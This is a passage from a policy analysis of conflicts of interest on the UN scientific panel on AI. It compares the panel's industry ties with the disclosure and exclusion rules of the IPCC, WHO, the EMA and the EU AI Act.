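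Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote because the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which in Ukraine's view raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The description fits Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and the only Russian on the panel. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 candidates at once, Ukraine could not reject one without withholding its support from the other 39.

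The UN's summary records no other complaint about an individual's ties. If any delegation was worried about the four employees of American technology companies, it either said nothing or raised the matter elsewhere.

The nationality limit spreads members across countries less than it appears to. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted 37 nationalities among the 40 members, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States. But nine members live in the United States and four in the UK, and only three live in Africa, although eight have African nationalities. Kherroubi Garcia also sees an advantage in this, because a scientist who has moved from Senegal to Princeton brings experience of both places.

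The nationality limit hardly matters for companies. The Microsoft employee is Ethiopian, the Google DeepMind employee French, the Meta employee German and the Salesforce employee Italian, so none of them counts toward the limit on Americans. Euronews noted that the two American nationals are a University of Minnesota professor and a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. A government worried about the influence of the American AI industry could not judge it from the members' nationalities.

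The limit of two members per affiliation is also loose. It applies to each employer separately, so 20 companies could fill all 40 seats without breaking it. Princeton and ETH Zürich have reached the limit, but no company has.

### How many members come from companies

The share of members from industry depends on what counts as industry. The table uses the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and each row includes everyone in the row above.

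| Definition | Members added | Total | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job at a large US technology firm | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) | 4 | 10% |
| Main job at any company | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) | 7 | 17.5% |
| Any role as a company's founder, executive or partner, past or present | Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions), Maria Ressa (Rappler), Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) | 12 | 30% |

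Several of these entries are debatable. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, and Orús and Neznamov also have research posts, so a stricter definition of "main job" would shorten the list. Ressa's company publishes news, and Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory. Without these two, the last total is 10, or 25%. Haitao Song's biography does not name an employer, so each of the true figures could be one higher.

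The panel's critics can therefore say accurately that almost a third of its members have business ties, and its defenders can say just as accurately that nine in ten do not work for big tech. The widest definition is the least useful for judging bias because it groups a journalist known for criticising technology platforms with Meta's research director. But it does show how many AI academics have started companies, and a founder's shares can matter as much as an employee's salary.

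Perhaps two of the 40 members are well placed to know how a frontier AI company develops and tests its models. These are Barral and Nickel, who work in research at companies that train leading general-purpose models. Tadesse works at a Microsoft lab that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Salesforce mainly sells business software. Nobody on the list works for xAI, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic, though the last two make some of the strongest models available.

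### The case for giving company scientists a seat

In its comments on the first draft of the UN resolution, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a federation of businesses, argued for seats for business on the panel. It wrote that many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector, so the panel should hear from the scientists who work on them. It asked the UN to interpret "multidisciplinary" to include people from business, and wanted all sectors to have equitable representation in the working groups. CCIA made much the same argument.

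Published papers leave out most failed experiments and contain little about what engineers at a frontier company now consider routine. On a panel that reviews published research, a scientist from such a company could prevent embarrassing mistakes by telling colleagues, for example, that a popular test stopped being informative a year ago or that a supposed limitation has an easy fix.

A ban would also shrink the pool of candidates. Most new AI PhDs go into industry, and those who stay in universities don't necessarily know the most about large models. Some places have so few local experts that excluding one would be noticeable. For example, Tadesse, who runs Microsoft's lab in Kenya, is one of only three members who live in Africa.

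But giving a company's employee a seat gives the panel less of the company's knowledge than the argument suggests. An employee who has seen unpublished test results is usually bound by a confidentiality agreement, which still applies after they join a UN body. The employee can use that knowledge to steer a discussion ("I wouldn't rely on that paper") but isn't free to explain why. Colleagues must then either trust a claim they can't check or ignore a warning that may be right.

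The ICC's comments also contain a tension. It welcomed the rule that members serve in their personal capacity, which it said would make the work impartial, but in the same document it asked for "representatives of the private sector", who would speak for others. If the purpose is to get a scientist's personal judgement, it should not matter much whether that scientist works at Google or has just left. A vote on the findings is the wrong way to hear the industry's views.

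Other comments in the document indicate what those views would be. The ICC wanted the panel to cover "existing efforts and best practices" as well as gaps, asked what the draft meant by "model biases", and suggested adding intellectual property to the Global Dialogue's discussions. These are normal requests from a business federation, and some would improve the text. A panel should receive them as submissions from an interested party.

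### The case against

A company's scientist may anticipate trouble with the employer and judge evidence differently as a result, without being told what to say. This is probably more common than direct instruction, which could leak and humiliate both of them. Suppose the UN Panel is considering a sentence that says companion chatbots have harmed some teenagers. A member whose employer sells such a chatbot may sincerely think the evidence is too thin, and may hold it to a standard that nobody applied to the previous sentence. The other members can't tell whether the objection comes from scientific caution or loyalty to the employer, and the member may not know either.

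Many technology companies pay their staff partly in stock, which can give company experts a financial interest in the body's findings. At a company the size of Google or Microsoft, a paragraph in a UN report will hardly move the share price, so this incentive is weak, and employees have more reason to think about their promotion prospects. At a start-up with one product, a finding about that product could greatly affect the value of the shares. This suggests that a rule aimed only at the largest companies would miss some of the strongest financial interests.

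Company experts can also have a conflict of interest when the panel examines a competitor. The UN Panel's first thematic brief dealt with a security breach by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. OpenAI has no employee on the panel, while two of its direct competitors, Google DeepMind and Meta, have one each. There is no sign that either member used the brief against OpenAI. But a company whose failures are being examined could reasonably ask who wrote the account, and it might be less willing to provide evidence next time.

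An assessment body can also lose credibility without anyone behaving badly. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that independence gives the panel its value, and that without it the panel is hard to tell apart from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI governance. They object that the panel asks readers to trust it without giving them any means of checking whether they should. They don't doubt the integrity of the prominent members whose research interests they see reflected in the panel's report, and they say explicitly that the missing information about members' interests is not evidence of capture.

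The panel's record so far is mildly reassuring. Although its members include four employees of large technology companies, it published the finding that assurance about frontier models depends largely on the goodwill of their developers, which no company would have chosen to say about itself. Those four members either agreed with the finding or could not prevent it. Outsiders cannot know what the report would have said without them, particularly because it notes that no member endorses every point but does not say who disagreed with what.

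The panel's current members include employees of four large companies, so the UN has accepted most of the damage to the panel's reputation that comes with industry members. It has gained little expertise in frontier AI in return, because most of the leading developers have no employees on the panel.

### Oil company authors in the IPCC

The IPCC has for decades let company employees, including some from oil companies, serve as authors of its reports. The lead authors of its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of global warming included Haroon Kheshgi, an ExxonMobil scientist, for the chapter on ways to cut emissions, and Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco, for the chapter on how governments and others could carry out those cuts. Both remained lead authors after environmental groups objected.

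The report's main conclusion was that holding warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. Two of its 91 authors and editors worked for oil companies, but their involvement clearly did not prevent a conclusion so unwelcome to the oil industry.

Influence on the details is harder to rule out. The chapter on emission cuts had to judge how far the world could rely on capturing carbon and storing it underground, a technology that would let oil companies sell oil for longer. Most of the research on this came from academic modellers, and the chapter's treatment of it may have been fair. But because one author worked for an oil company, critics had a reason to doubt the chapter, including the other authors' work on it.

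The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. Kheshgi and Babiker were 2% of the team, whereas the four employees of large US technology firms are 10% of the UN Panel. IPCC authors also submit their drafts to outside reviewers and then to governments, while members of the UN Panel make the final decision on their own text. Climate scientists outside the oil industry could check almost everything their two colleagues said against public data, but AI researchers at universities often can't check claims about unreleased models.

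Exxon's history also shows the limits of expertise as an argument for membership. From the late 1970s, the company's scientists forecast global warming accurately, while the company spent years publicly casting doubt on the science. Management decided what the company told the public, and giving one of those researchers a seat on an assessment body would not have changed that unless the company had also released the forecasts.

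### The EU's rule on independence from providers

Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars expert members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one, during their two-year term. The article includes the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", which leave some room for discretion over harmless contracts.

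The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left out that qualification. It also applied the rule from the time of application, so a company scientist could not apply first and resign only if chosen. Every candidate had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

Former employees are welcome, however. The declaration form covers jobs and consulting over the past five years, but a job that ended the week before the application does not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, are among the 60 members. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) mentions the panel's industry experience as a strength. According to the Commission's page on the panel, most experts work at universities,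 and the others for public-sector bodies, independent research groups or civil society.

Appointing former employees of frontier companies is a sensible way to get inside knowledge from people who no longer work for those companies. They still know how a company runs its tests and which published claims its own staff don't take seriously. That knowledge goes out of date, perhaps within a year or two at the current pace. Some former employees also keep shares in their old company, which disclosure can address, or have fallen out with it, which can leave a grudge that is harder to declare.

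The rule is broad because, under the AI Act, a "provider" can be any organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Applied to the UN Panel, the rule would exclude the four employees of American companies, and probably Neznamov and Orús. It might also exclude Leslie Teo, who leads work on an open-source language model for AI Singapore and has no obvious commercial reason to favour the industry. The rule is narrower on shareholdings, since a professor with a large holding of Microsoft shares would only have to declare them.

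This rule also causes fewer problems for the EU than it would for the UN. If the EU scientific panel lacks information about a model, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the company. The UN Panel cannot do this and must rely on what companies publish or volunteer, so it would benefit more from people with inside knowledge of the companies.

The EU panel excludes company staff, but it still discusses the subjects that companies know best. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how far anyone can monitor what models do, and on AI systems that improve themselves. It is unclear whether the panel has enough evidence to advise well on these subjects, and its advice so far is too recent to judge.

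An employment rule does not prevent one scientist from having influence in several bodies. Yoshua Bengio, who has a leading role in the other two bodies, is also a member of the EU panel. He meets the rule because he works for no AI company, but a scientist who disagrees with him about the risks of AI will now encounter him in all three bodies.

For a new body that assesses frontier models, barring current employees of the companies it assesses most closely from membership seems better than either existing rule. The ban would be narrower than the EU's, so it would not exclude people like Teo, and it would remove the conflict of interest that outsiders find hardest to overlook. The body would lose some good scientists as members, but it could still use most of their knowledge by giving them a different role.

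### Roles short of membership

Each of these roles lets a company's experts contribute without a vote on the findings.

| Role | What the body gains | What it risks | Rule that contains the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of drafts | Corrections from people who know the systems | Pressure on the wording, and early sight of unwelcome findings | Publish each comment with the reviewer's name and employer |
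| Witness at a hearing | Answers to the body's own questions, on the record | Rehearsed answers from policy staff | The body picks the scientist it wants to hear and publishes the exchange |
| Secondee for a fixed term | Daily help with technical material | A helper who will go back to the company, having seen drafts and perhaps rivals' secrets | The body pays the salary and keeps the secondee away from work on the employer or its competitors |
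| Industry advisory group | The views of many companies at once | A permanent lobby with better access than anyone else | Other groups get the same access, and the minutes are public |

Reviewing drafts is the easiest role to open to company experts. The IPCC lets anyone with relevant expertise register as a reviewer, including people who work for companies, and an AI assessment body could do the same. The main difficulty is that a frontier company can assign ten people to a draft for a week, while a professor reads it in the evenings. The comments may therefore lean heavily towards the industry's views, even if each one is fair. Publishing the comments lets readers see the imbalance but does not correct it. Much then depends on how the authors answer the comments, which is a matter for the drafting rules.

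Hearings are useful for questions that papers do not cover, such as why a company stopped using a certain safety test. Under the EU regulation, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties if at least three panel members ask for one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded, but it does not have to publish what the witnesses said, so readers cannot check whether the testimony supports the conclusions. Publishing a transcript, with genuine secrets removed, would let them do so.

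The UN Panel has a looser arrangement. The UN General Assembly's resolution says it "may also consult informally with external experts" and doesn't require it to record who they were. An informal conversation can be more candid than a hearing, but a company scientist who talks to members privately may have more influence than one who sits on the panel, because the panel member's name is on a public list. The panel could list the people it consulted and their employers in each report, since the resolution doesn't prevent this.

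Secondment is the riskiest of the four, though it sounds the most modest. A secondee holds no vote and may stay for only six months, but would do the same kind of work that gives the IPCC's support units their influence. The UN resolution has no rule on secondment. Its ban on UN employees applies to the panel's members, and it invites the private sector to support the panel's work, so a company could offer to lend someone to the secretariat.

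Secondees make sense for narrow technical jobs, such as explaining how to read the logs from an automated test, but they should probably not write any part of a report. Where a body has the money, hiring someone who has already left the company is better, because a former employee does not need to please a manager they will soon work for again.

An advantage of an industry advisory group is that companies can hear and dispute each other's claims. The EU's Advisory Forum is similar, but it advises on the AI Act as a whole and includes civil society and universities as well as business. The law requires a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *Article 67*. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, and five public agencies and standards bodies have permanent places, as the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026),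 reported.

Balance has been hard to achieve. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 registered non-profits among the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, and asked whether the forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". ECNL is a civil-society group with its own member on the forum, so it has an interest in more seats for groups like itself. The other four-fifths include universities as well as companies. But a forum of this size will do most of its work in smaller groups, and companies can more easily pay people to attend every meeting.

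The Commission also took nine months after the call closed to choose the forum's members, and ECNL points out that outside groups had no structured way to comment while the Commission was preparing important guidelines in early 2026. Large companies generally have other ways to reach officials, so such a delay hurts the groups that the balance rule is supposed to help.

The EU keeps the forum, where companies can argue their case, separate from the scientific panel, where experts without company jobs judge the evidence. The industry council in the Oxford proposal would have been less separate from the experts, because it would have commented on their drafts.

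Hearings offer an assessment body the most benefit for the least risk of the four roles, if the body chooses the questions and the public can read the answers. Open review is also useful because it catches errors that nobody thought to ask about. The UN Panel could do both now, but changing who may have a seat will take longer because its members serve until February 2029.

### A separate forum for company leaders

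The UN system has also created a body in which technology executives are full members. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, with Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff as co-chairs. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) listed the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president and a co-founder of Anthropic among the members. The commission has 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026).

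ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes a group of leaders who will look for "practical pathways" to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation. The commission is not an assessment body, and its organisers do not present it as one. Its model is the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years to promote internet access and attract investment in it. ITU says the new commission will complement the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.

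Benioff told Axios that the point was to bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". allAfrica reported that Kagame said at the launch that success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors. This is plausible for the commission's practical aims, because building data centres in countries that have none, or getting AI tools into clinics, requires the involvement of the people who control the money and the chips.

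Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, immediately criticised the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". It predicted scepticism or even a backlash, citing polls in which Americans had little confidence in large technology companies and worried about politicians' closeness to them. It also pointed out that news of the commission broke on 1 July, the day the UN Panel published its preliminary report on the risks and impacts of AI, and a week after Guterres had told AI companies to "come clean" about the costs of their data centres.

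Axios was instead concerned that the group would struggle to agree on anything concrete when governments are so far apart on regulation. It thought the commission might do best at extending AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. The first meeting, on 8 July in Geneva, did little to settle whether the group could agree on specifics, because few people would oppose what the commissioners called for. ITU reported that they wanted urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical AI solutions.

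A separate forum is a reasonable way to keep company leaders out of an assessment. Executives can make their case and offer resources there, but they have no vote on what the evidence shows. Anthropic and Amazon have leaders on the commission but no employees on the UN Panel.

The commission and the panel are not fully separate, though. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission, while its chief scientist sits on the UN Panel. ITU runs the commission's secretariat, supplies staff to the panel's secretariat, and helped review the panel's candidates. Their subjects also overlap, because the commission plans to consider the limitations of large language models and the effects of concentrated computing power, which are both questions for scientists. If the commission publishes a view on them, many readers will see a UN logo and assume the view has the same authority as a finding by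 the panel.

ITU could reduce the confusion by assigning different staff to the two bodies and by having the commission cite the panel on scientific questions instead of issuing its own conclusions. The panel should treat anything the commission publishes about AI's capabilities or risks as a statement by interested parties, and scrutinize it as it would a company's press release.

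## Declaring interests and acting on them

Barring current employees of frontier companies from membership would settle only the simplest cases. A professor may run a laboratory on a company's money, an academic may own shares in a start-up, and the head of a research institute may depend on a donor who has invested in AI. Older scientific bodies have a procedure for such ties, which comes down to five steps:

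1. Define which interests count and how far back they go.
2. Collect a declaration from each expert before the work starts, and keep it up to date.
3. Have someone with no stake in the appointment judge each declaration.
4. Publish the interests that matter.
5. Act on them. The expert may have to sell a holding, step back from part of the work (recusal) or leave.

The IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, all follow some version of these steps. They differ most on the fourth. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, WHO discloses them to the other participants at the start of a meeting and publishes a summary afterwards, and the EMA puts every declaration online.

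### Which interests count

The IPCC (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, a strongly held point of view. A scientist who is sure that carbon capture will fail has a bias, which the IPCC deals with by also appointing people who disagree. The scientist has a conflict of interest only if they could gain directly and materially from the report's conclusions.

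The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) requires authors to answer questions about jobs, consulting, grants, shares, patents, board seats and expert testimony, and to state who pays for their IPCC travel. They must also declare relevant interests of their employers and funders. They may leave out pension and mutual funds that are broadly diversified and beyond their control.

WHO looks further back, counting an interest as current if it arose in the four years before the work. A shareholding in one company, or a year's consulting fees from it, becomes "significant" above $5,000, a threshold that WHO (2014) lowered from $10,000. WHO also treats some opinions as interests. It expects its experts to hold views, but one who leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question under review may have to declare this, because they could be expected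 to defend that position.

The European Medicines Agency (2024) divides experts' interests in drug companies into direct and indirect ones. Direct interests include working or consulting for a company, owning shares in it and receiving money from it personally. Indirect interests include a company's grant to the expert's university and the direct interests of a partner, child or parent. The agency also treats anyone who owns most of a drug company, or has significant influence over its decisions, as a drug company. A similar rule would be useful to an AI body because investors in frontier companies may also fund research institutes.

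### Who judges the declarations

None of the three bodies gives this job to real outsiders. In the IPCC, the bureau of each working group judges its own authors, and a Conflict of Interest Committee judges the leadership and the hard cases. The IPCC set up the committee in 2011 with all thirteen elected members of its Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise (IPCC, 2016). The leaders therefore mostly judge one another, although they must withdraw from their own cases.

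At WHO, the official responsible for the meeting normally does the first review of an expert's declaration. That official has probably spent weeks finding the right expert and would prefer not to start again. WHO has a compliance office for doubtful cases, but it relies on the same official to notice them. EMA staff have less discretion because they apply a published grid that sets out how each type of interest affects an expert's eligibility for each role. An AI body of 40 people could have declarations reviewed by two or three outsiders who neither choose its members nor work on its reports.

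The judges also need to know whether a declaration is complete. The IPCC tells its authors that it relies on their "professionalism, common sense, and honesty". WHO officials search the internet for undeclared interests, and for some meetings they publish candidates' names and biographies for at least two weeks so that the public can report anything missing. The European Medicines Agency checks declarations before and after experts start work and has a "breach of trust" procedure for incomplete or incorrect ones.

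Relying on people to declare their interests honestly has not worked well in medicine. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites a systematic review in which 32% of clinical guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Institutions also break their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) identified 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline whose disclosures showed that most of the committee had ties to biomedical companies. These organisations had collected and published the information but apparently had not acted on it.

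### What happens after a declaration

| | IPCC | WHO | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Current interests only | The past four years | Current interests, and some past ties for three years |
| Who judges | Working-group bureau, with a committee for leaders and hard cases | The official responsible, with the compliance office in doubtful cases | Agency staff, using a published grid |
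| What the public sees | Nothing, unless an author stays on with an unresolved conflict | A summary in the report | Every declaration and CV, plus minutes that record restrictions |
| What can follow | Sale of the interest, recusal or no appointment | Participation with disclosure, partial exclusion or total exclusion | A complete bar, or limits that depend on the tie and the role |

An IPCC author whose conflict cannot be resolved may stay only in exceptional circumstances, if the author offers a "unique contribution" and the committee thinks it can prevent any harm to the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author stay. It keeps all other forms in an archive for five years after the assessment cycle ends, then destroys them.

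WHO officials choose among their three options by asking what a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would conclude. They should make sure the chair has no conflict and aim for a majority of experts without one. According to WHO's declaration form for experts (WHO 2020), participants hear about all potentially significant interests at the start and say whether anything has changed. An expert who refuses to let WHO disclose a potentially significant conflict cannot take part.

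The EMA holds people who lead the work to a higher standard than ordinary members. Former employees of a drug company may join a committee, but for three years they may not take part in anything concerning that company's products, and they cannot chair the committee at all. Members must also tell the agency as soon as they intend to take a company job, even before they sign a contract, and their involvement ends that day. AI researchers change employers often, so an AI body should have a similar rule.

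Partial recusal suits the EMA because its committees mostly consider one product at a time, and a member can leave the room when a company's drug comes up. An annual report on AI is harder to divide. An employee of a frontier company has an interest in the chapters on safety, jobs, competition and children, and would have little left to work on after withdrawing from all of them. A professor with one grant from the same company could more easily withdraw from a few pages.

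### One case under three sets of rules

Suppose an assessment body is about to write a chapter on whether businesses can safely leave AI coding agents unsupervised, and one company sells most of these agents. Three people have offered to help:

- An engineer at the company owns $60,000 of its shares.
- A professor studies how such agents fail. The company has given the university $400,000 for this research.
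- The director of a research institute has argued for years, on the institute's behalf, that unsupervised agents should be illegal. A foundation provides most of the institute's money, and its founder owns a small stake in the company.

All three cases are invented, and the IPCC and WHO leave room for judgement, so the table gives likely results. The EMA results are based on treating an AI company as if it were a drug company.

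| | IPCC | WHO | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Sells the shares, and may have to recuse or stay out | Sits out the chapter at least, and probably the whole project | Barred |
| Professor | Probably serves, and the public never learns of the grant | Serves with the grant made public, or sits out the decisions | Serves, but cannot lead work on the company's products |
| Director | Serves alongside someone with the opposite view | Declares the institute's position, and may sit out the decisions | Serves without restriction |

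The outcome for the engineer is least certain under the IPCC's rules. The IPCC expects its author teams to include people with different affiliations, and it has let oil company employees serve as lead authors. Under the EMA's rules, the shares and the job are each disqualifying, so selling the shares would not make the engineer eligible.

At the EMA, the grant would be a direct interest and would keep the professor off the committee if the company had paid the professor personally, or had paid the university to help develop its product. WHO, by contrast, counts private research money as a direct interest whether the expert or the university receives it.

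The systems differ most on how they would treat the director. The EMA's categories don't cover the director's public position, and the foundation would count as a company only if it had significant influence over the seller of the agents, which a small stake doesn't provide. WHO's rule on fixed positions was written for someone like the director. The engineer would face questions about money under any of these systems. But advocates and donor-funded institutes are common in AI, and only WHO is likely to restrict their part in the work. An AI body should copy WHO on public positions and the EMA on nearly everything else.

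### How much ties matter

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) is a Cochrane systematic review of studies that compared the recommendations of people with and without conflicts of interest. Two reviewers independently selected the studies, extracted the data and assessed the risk of bias. The 21 included studies covered 106 clinical guidelines, 1,809 advisory committee reports, 340 opinion pieces and 497 narrative reviews.

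The result is a risk ratio, which is the share of favourable recommendations in documents with financial conflicts divided by the share in documents without them. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Only some of the studies had usable data for these calculations.

| Type of document | Documents analysed | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
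| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If half of the documents without conflicts recommended a drug, a ratio of 1.26 would mean about 63% of those with conflicts did. Each of the first four intervals includes 1, so the results for each of these types of document are consistent with conflicts making no difference. The combined interval excludes 1, but the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance.

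Fifteen of the 21 studies were also at risk of confounding, because they compared documents that differed in more than their authors' ties. A company with an excellent drug may earn more and hire more consultants, and the drug's quality would then explain both the ties and the praise. A company may also hire experts who already like its product. Nejstgaard and colleagues conclude that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

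The figure for advisory committees is the most relevant to an AI panel, but those committees vote for or against a drug. A panel that makes no recommendations would show bias through softer wording or omitted topics, which are much harder to count.

Only one study in the review looked at a non-financial interest. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (risk ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Twelve guidelines are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason to ask whether a panel with many AI safety researchers would rate safety as more important than a panel of labour economists would.

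### Why publication is not enough

Publishing declarations is easy, and an institution may do nothing more. Laboratory experiments suggest that disclosure alone can make matters worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Advisers could also become more biased after disclosing, because they felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning and had a reason to exaggerate more if they expected listeners to discount what they said.

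Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. They used a grid of 900 dots, of which 409 were filled. Advisers knew the number of filled dots, while the people they advised saw only nine dots and earned $5 for guessing the number to within 10. The advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't.

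In a second experiment, advisers could refuse the conflict and instead earn money only when the guess was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict. When they knew they would have to disclose it, only 33% did, and the people they advised were right more often (35% against 14%). In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was mandatory.

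Sah later repeated one of the original studies, in which advisers advised people on house prices, and again found that the advice was more biased after disclosure. The effects on the people advised were weak or absent in the new data, but after combining the two studies, Sah found that they lost money overall.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for instance when listeners can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Most experts with conflicts believe what they say, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he is defending his own work. But the objection fits AI well, because the answers to many questions about AI are uncertain.

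Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that Chen and colleagues (2019) studied American states that require public disclosure of payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more, so disclosure seems to have discouraged the least important ties.

These results are a reason for an AI body to announce early that it will publish declarations. A researcher who knows this can turn down a consulting offer, but one who already has a company grant that pays five doctoral students can't easily give it back. The experiments paired one adviser with one uninformed listener, whereas a panel member argues with colleagues who know the field, so telling those colleagues about a conflict may do more good than telling the public.

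### Whether to manage conflicts or exclude them

In September 2024, before the EU had chosen its scientific panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the European Commission to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act provides for the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts on the panel, which ICCL considers impossible in these circumstances. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

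ICCL also argued that if the experts were not objectively impartial, companies would challenge the resulting decisions in court and win, as had happened in a case about a medicine that March. The European Medicines Agency cites that judgment as one reason for its latest review, which added restrictions. ICCL's argument is strong for the EU panel, whose advice can lead to action against a named company. It hardly applies to the UN Panel, because companies can dispute its reports but have no decision to overturn.

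The usual objection to excluding experts is that it shrinks the pool. EFPIA (2024), the federation of Europe's research-based drug companies, made this case when the EMA consulted on its new policy, stressing the importance of "expertise-driven scientific assessment". Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reported the federation's warning that strict interpretations of the rules could make staffing harder as research becomes more specialised. The federation's members benefit if experts with industry ties remain eligible, but the warning could still be true. The EMA itself aims to balance impartiality against access to the best expertise.

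ICCL answers that the Commission and EU governments fund the best academics in their fields and will have no trouble filling a panel. But its letter also quotes an American official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that is right, a panel of entirely neutral academics will be hard to assemble. ICCL's fallback is to send experts with conflicts to the AI Act's advisory forum.

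The pool of suitable experts is smaller for some subjects than for others. The UN had so many applicants for each seat that it could have rejected most of them for their ties without running short of good scientists. Far fewer people have recently trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them have worked for a company that builds one. The European Medicines Agency handles similar shortages by letting a specialist whose ties would bar or limit membership give evidence as an "expert witness", but take no part in the discussion or the conclusions.

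The Commission's eventual rules excluded experts who work for AI providers and required others to declare their shares, which fell short of what ICCL wanted. It would be better to exclude experts who currently work for, directly hold shares in or receive personal payments from the companies a body assesses most closely, and to manage other ties. The body would lose few people this way, because an expert can sell shares or stop consulting within weeks. It would lose many more if it excluded everyone whose university has received company money.

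### What the UN Panel has done

In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its members' duty to disclose their interests as a safeguard of impartiality. The FAQ does not mention anyone who judges the disclosures, any plan to publish them or any rule on recusal. The UN has therefore publicly described only the second of the five steps.

Tucker and four colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published the fullest criticism on 8 July 2026, a week after the preliminary report. They noted that the report did not declare members' interests and gave no details of the panel's donors beyond their names. They wanted evidence that the panel was independent of states as well as industry, and said it was unclear whether governments could filter its findings or whether it set its own agenda. The members control their findings and the subjects of their briefs, which partly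 answers these questions.

Their other objections concern the report's content:

- The panel warns that developers test their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.
- It presents a smooth consensus, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement.
- It gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research of some of its most prominent members.
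- It dwells on the weaknesses of current governance instead of building on instruments already in use, such as the EU AI Act.

That the report emphasizes its members' own research areas is weak evidence of anything improper. Scientists study what they think is important, and they tend to emphasize the same topics when they serve on a panel. In IPCC terms this is bias, and the remedy is to add people with other views. But readers can't tell whether the panel did this, because it has not explained how it ranked its topics.

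Tucker and colleagues made five proposals:

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and replies to expert feedback.
3. Show competing scientific views, with consistent terms for how confident the panel is in each.
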